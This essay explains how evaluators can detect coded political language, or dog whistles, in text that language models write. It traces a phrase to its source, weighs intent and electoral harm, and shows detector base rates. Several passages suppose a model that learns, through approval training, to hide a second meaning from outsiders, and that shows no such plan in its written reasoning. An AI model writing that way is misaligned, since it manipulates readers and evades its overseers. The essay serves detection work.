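Reporters once asked Cullen Sheehan, a spokesman for Senator Coleman, whether someone else had bought suits for the senator. Sheehan answered that the senator "has reported every gift he has ever received" and repeated this sentence in response to every follow-up question. In *Bias in Semantic and Discourse Interpretation*, Asher and Paul (2018) imagine two juries judging this exchange. A jury that distrusts Sheehan would conclude that he dodged the question, while a jury of his supporters would conclude that he answered it indirectly.

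The juries read Sheehan's sentence differently because they started with different opinions of him, not because it contains a code. An evaluator who finds that two audiences read a text differently therefore has to show that a particular phrase causes the difference, which she can do with the paraphrased control from the two-audience test. She then has to find out where the phrase came from and whether it does any harm.

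### Where the phrase came from

Suppose a language model writes a campaign speech containing "wonder-working power", and churchgoers see a meaning in the phrase that other readers miss. The user may have asked for coded language, the model may have repeated a phrase from its training text, or training on an audience's approval, as in *Moloch's Bargain*, may have made the model more likely to use it.

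The evaluator should start with the records: the user's prompts, the standing instructions from the company that runs the product, and any material the system looked up before it wrote. Fus-Holmedal points out that a denial often works because nobody has evidence against it. A driver who asks a police officer, "Can we take care of the ticket on the spot?" can later say she meant to pay the fine by card. The records can supply that evidence, as when a user has typed "include something only evangelicals will notice."

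She can then rerun the model under different conditions. The invented numbers in the table show the pattern each origin might produce. Each entry is the number of speeches, out of 200, that contain the phrase.

| What the evaluator runs | The user asked for a code | The model repeats a familiar phrase | Approval training favours the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's original prompt | 150 | 24 | 60 |
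| A neutral prompt, mixed audience | 0 | 24 | 60 |
| A neutral prompt, audience without churchgoers | 0 | 23 | 5 |
| A neutral prompt, mixed audience, model before approval training | 0 | 25 | 6 |

If the phrase never appears in 200 neutral runs, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 1.5 per cent. But at that rate, a user who generated 50 drafts would have a 53 per cent chance of seeing the phrase at least once, and could pick that draft without having asked for a code. The evaluator should therefore look at the drafts the user rejected as well as the one the user kept.

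Changing the stated audience can also mislead the evaluator. Writing about churches is full of hymn phrases, so a mention of churchgoers might prompt one by association alone. To test for this, the evaluator can ask for speeches to churchgoers alone, to secular voters alone and to both together. If association explains the hymn phrase, it should appear more or less often along with openly religious language. If the model instead writes openly religious speeches for churchgoers alone, but keeps only the hymn phrase when secular voters are also present, it is adapting to what outsiders would notice.

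Usually only the developer can run the model as it was before approval training. Without that comparison, an outside evaluator may be unable to tell whether the model just learned a habit from old speeches or approval training strengthened it. The model's written reasoning helps if it mentions a plan to hide the second meaning from some readers. Reasoning that mentions no such plan proves little, because Gemini's clues in the picture game used shared stories, but its reasoning seldom connected those stories with the other player.

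### Whether intention matters

The linguist Kimberly Witten defines a dog whistle as a speech act designed to have two plausible interpretations. Saul adopts this definition for overt, intentional dog whistles. She calls a dog whistle unintentional if a speaker unwittingly uses words or images that would be a dog whistle if used on purpose, requiring only that they have the same effect as an intentional one.

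Saul considers treating the creators of a covert dog whistle as its real speakers whenever anyone else repeats it, but decides against this because people who repeat a dog whistle are still responsible for paying attention to the effects of what they say. She also mentions a suggestion that "crafty", in sports commentary, signals that a player is white, although nobody set out to give the word that effect. A language model could pick up such a signal from its training text, in which case there would be no original manipulator to find. The model cannot take responsibility as a commentator can, so in practice the people who train it, deploy it or publish its text are responsible.

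Fus-Holmedal describes politicians who spread racist messages without realising how racist the messages are, because they care only about whether this wins votes. Approval training can similarly reinforce a phrase without anyone knowing why the audience prefers it.

It is often hard to tell what the people behind a post knew. In August 2026 the US Department of Education posted a video praising Donald Trump as a "tiger", then removed it after users pointed out that the original clip referred to Adolf Hitler. *Department of Education Deletes Post That Appears to Liken Trump to Hitler* (reinheitsgebot, 2026), a post on the discussion site Drudge Retort, quotes this account from Forbes. The removal is consistent with an honest mistake, but also with someone having known the source and hoped that others would not.

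The US Department of Homeland Security posted a picture of Uncle Sam at a crossroads with the caption "Which way, American man?" Michigan Public's *What's behind the Trump administration's immigration memes?* (2025) compares the caption to a meme that some right-wing accounts use. The meme borrows the title of *Which Way Western Man?*, a 1978 book by the white nationalist William Gayley Simpson, which argues that Hitler was right. The caption's writer may have known the book, only the meme, or neither, and the resemblance does not show which.

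Colorado law enforcement officials could worry about the department's recruitment posts for Immigration and Customs Enforcement without settling that question. They warned that the posts contained so many white supremacist themes that they could endanger the public, according to internal records that Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained and described in *ICE Recruitment Tweets Are So Racist That Cops Feared They Could Incite*.

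Whether an evaluator needs to establish intention depends on what she has to decide. A developer deciding whether to retrain a model needs to know how a coded phrase affects readers and how often it appears. Accusing a user requires evidence that the user knew the code. A developer who learns about the effect and releases the next model unchanged can no longer claim to be unaware of it.

### What a coded appeal does to an election

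Robert Goodin and Michael Saward argued in 2005 that dog whistles undermine the mandate of the politicians who win with them. In their example, which Saul quotes, a conservative party sends racists a coded message that its traditional supporters would reject. Half of its voters choose it for the coded message, and the other half for its decent record on race. The party's majority gives it a mandate to rule, but it has no mandate for either policy on race because its voters endorsed opposite policies.

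Saul thinks the code can also cast doubt on the party's mandate to rule. Suppose the party wins by 55 votes to 45, and 20 of its 55 voters understood the code. If 6 of the other 35 care about race more than anything else, and would have voted for the opponent had they understood the code, then their understanding it would have made the party lose by 49 to 51.

Demetris Tillyris replies in *Dog-whistling and democracy* that elections rarely produce policy mandates. People often vote for a party because it seems to be for people like them. Manifestos combine many unrelated policies, and Goodin has conceded that no single proposition in them commands a majority. A dog whistle therefore cannot deprive the winner of a policy mandate if an honest campaign would not have produced one.

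This is a good answer to the claim about policy mandates, but it does not address the six voters. Someone who reads a manifesto and supports the party despite one bad policy has at least weighed that policy, while a voter who misses a code cannot weigh what it means. The objection to dog whistles is therefore stronger if it is about what voters were able to know. An evaluator can also measure this by counting how many outsiders withdraw their support when they read the open version.

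The objection does not easily apply to covert dog whistles. Some viewers of the Willie Horton advertisement voted for reasons they would have rejected on reflection, but they had not misunderstood a policy. Saul points out that the music in a commercial and a candidate's looks influence voters in much the same way, so if such influence cancelled a mandate, no winner would ever have one.

Tillyris also argues that a dog whistle can be a "lesser vice" than open racism. He reasons that a politician who hides a racist appeal acknowledges that it is unacceptable in public, whereas one who makes it openly gives minorities reason to be afraid and encourages people who hate them. He accepts that racist dog whistles can still perpetuate injustice. His comparison is less useful for judging a language model's output, because the model could usually have written a speech with no racist appeal.

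The argument about voters applies to any speech a candidate uses, including one that a model wrote. It doesn't apply to an assistant that answers questions on nobody's behalf, because the assistant isn't seeking office. An evaluator who objects to a coded phrase in that assistant's answers needs to identify some other harm, such as contempt for a group or a false claim that only insiders understand.

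### Codes that do no harm

In nineteenth-century Russia, Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin satirised social ills in allegories meant to get past the tsar's censors. He called this Aesopian language, after Aesop's fables. Writers across the Soviet Union later used the same technique, in Russian and other languages. Their allegories are double-coded messages in which the censors are the out-group.

Political allusions can be mild too. Tillyris cites Bill Clinton's 2004 speech endorsing John Kerry, which Clinton built around the biblical phrase "send me". In 2009 Barack Obama spoke of "American dreams that are being deferred", and black listeners recognised the words of the poet Langston Hughes. Tillyris thinks even a covert appeal for a good cause is somewhat manipulative. Saul's example of film references in Bugs Bunny cartoons is hardly manipulative at all, because children lose nothing by missing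 them.

To judge harm, an evaluator can ask what outsiders would do if they understood the code, and whether they have a right to do it. Voters, for example, have a right to change their minds about a candidate. A censor may have the legal power to punish a novelist, but few people outside the regime would call that a right worth protecting. The technique is the same in both cases, so the evaluator cannot judge harm from the wording alone, and a filter that removed every double-coded message would help the censor.

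### Listeners who hear codes everywhere

Henderson and McCready describe a *hypervigilant* listener, who hears codes everywhere. Their persona model suggests how this could happen. In the earlier worked example, a coded phrase raised a savvy listener's probability that a politician held a controversial view from 0.2 to 0.75. Now suppose the politician uses an ordinary phrase that everyone uses with probability 0.05, whatever their views. The savvy listener's probability stays at 0.2. A listener who wrongly thinks that people with the view use the phrase with probability 0.6 moves from 0.2 to 0.75, as if it were a code.

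Another listener might judge the phrase correctly but start at 0.7 because she distrusts the politician. She will still be at 0.7 after the speech, even if it is innocent. Asher and Paul also describe a formal result showing that an interpretation that comes from a bias can strengthen that bias. If the listener who reached 0.75 by mistake makes the same mistake about the next speech, she moves to 0.97.

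Hypervigilance can be reasonable for people whom a hostile politician could hurt, because missing a real code may harm them more than suspecting an innocent phrase. An evaluator has a different task, and she can reduce both missed codes and false alarms by counting how often ordinary writers use the phrase and by hiding the author's name from readers. She should also include some texts known to contain no code, and count how often her readers or LLM judges report one.

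A listener can be right that a text has a deliberate double meaning but wrong about what it is. In a 2025 advertisement for the clothing company American Eagle, the actress Sydney Sweeney crosses out "genes" on a poster that says she has great genes and replaces it with "jeans". Elshaikh writes that in the fierce debate that followed, a vocal minority called the advertisement a dog whistle for eugenics. The company obviously intended the pun, since the advertisement shows both words, but that is not evidence that it intended a message about eugenics.

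### How many flagged texts are really coded

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if codes are rare. Suppose that 1 text in 100 is coded. A detector has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, which here means that it flags 80 per cent of coded texts, and a specificity of 95 per cent, which means that it leaves 95 per cent of the other texts alone. Out of 10,000 texts, 100 are coded, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495. The share of flagged texts that are really coded is

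80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14 per cent

An evaluator who accused the author of every flagged text would be wrong about six times out of seven. The table shows how the share of wrong accusations changes with the frequency of codes and the detector's specificity, with sensitivity held at 80 per cent.

| How common codes are | Flagged texts that are coded, 95% specificity | Flagged texts that are coded, 99% specificity |
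|---|---|---|
| 1 text in 1,000 | 1.6% | 7.4% |
| 1 text in 100 | 13.9% | 44.7% |
| 1 text in 6 | 76.2% | 94.1% |

Kruk and her colleagues found that roughly one in six passages containing a term from the glossary used it as code. Searching for listed terms first can therefore make a detector's flags much more reliable, though it misses unlisted codes. The detector would probably also make more mistakes on these passages, because innocent uses of a listed term are harder to recognise as innocent than texts without one.

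A second check also helps. If another detector with the same accuracy were run on the 575 flagged texts and made its errors independently, it would flag 64 of the coded texts and about 25 of the others, so 72 per cent of the texts flagged twice would be coded. Two language models trained on similar text are unlikely to make independent errors, so people who know the community would make a better second check.

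### What an evaluator can claim

An evaluator should claim only what her evidence supports. The table lists conclusions she might reach about a text that a model wrote.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Two audiences read the text differently | Their interpretations or reactions differ by more than chance |
| A phrase in the text causes the difference | The difference disappears when she paraphrases the phrase |
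| The text works as a dog whistle | Insiders respond to the coded meaning, outsiders miss it, and an open version loses outsiders' support |
| The model tends to write such texts | The phrase keeps appearing in response to neutral prompts |
| Approval training favoured the phrase | The phrase becomes more common after training, but not after the same training with an audience that has no insiders |
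| Someone designed the text to be read differently | Records show that a person requested or chose the phrase for its two meanings |

Evidence for a conclusion low in the table does not guarantee the ones above it. For example, a user may ask for a code and get one that insiders fail to recognise, or that everyone recognises, so the text was designed to be read differently by different audiences but isn't. These conclusions also don't establish harm, since a harmless Aesopian story could satisfy several of them.

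The hymn experiment supports calling "wonder-working power" a dog whistle, at least for first impressions. It cannot show that Bush's speechwriters designed it as one, and Michael Gerson denied that they did. Nobody appears to have tested Grok's phrase "every damn time" on two audiences, but if Grok used it as often as Aaron Reichlin-Melnick said, the system had a tendency to write it. That does not imply that anyone at xAI chose the phrase for its coded meaning.
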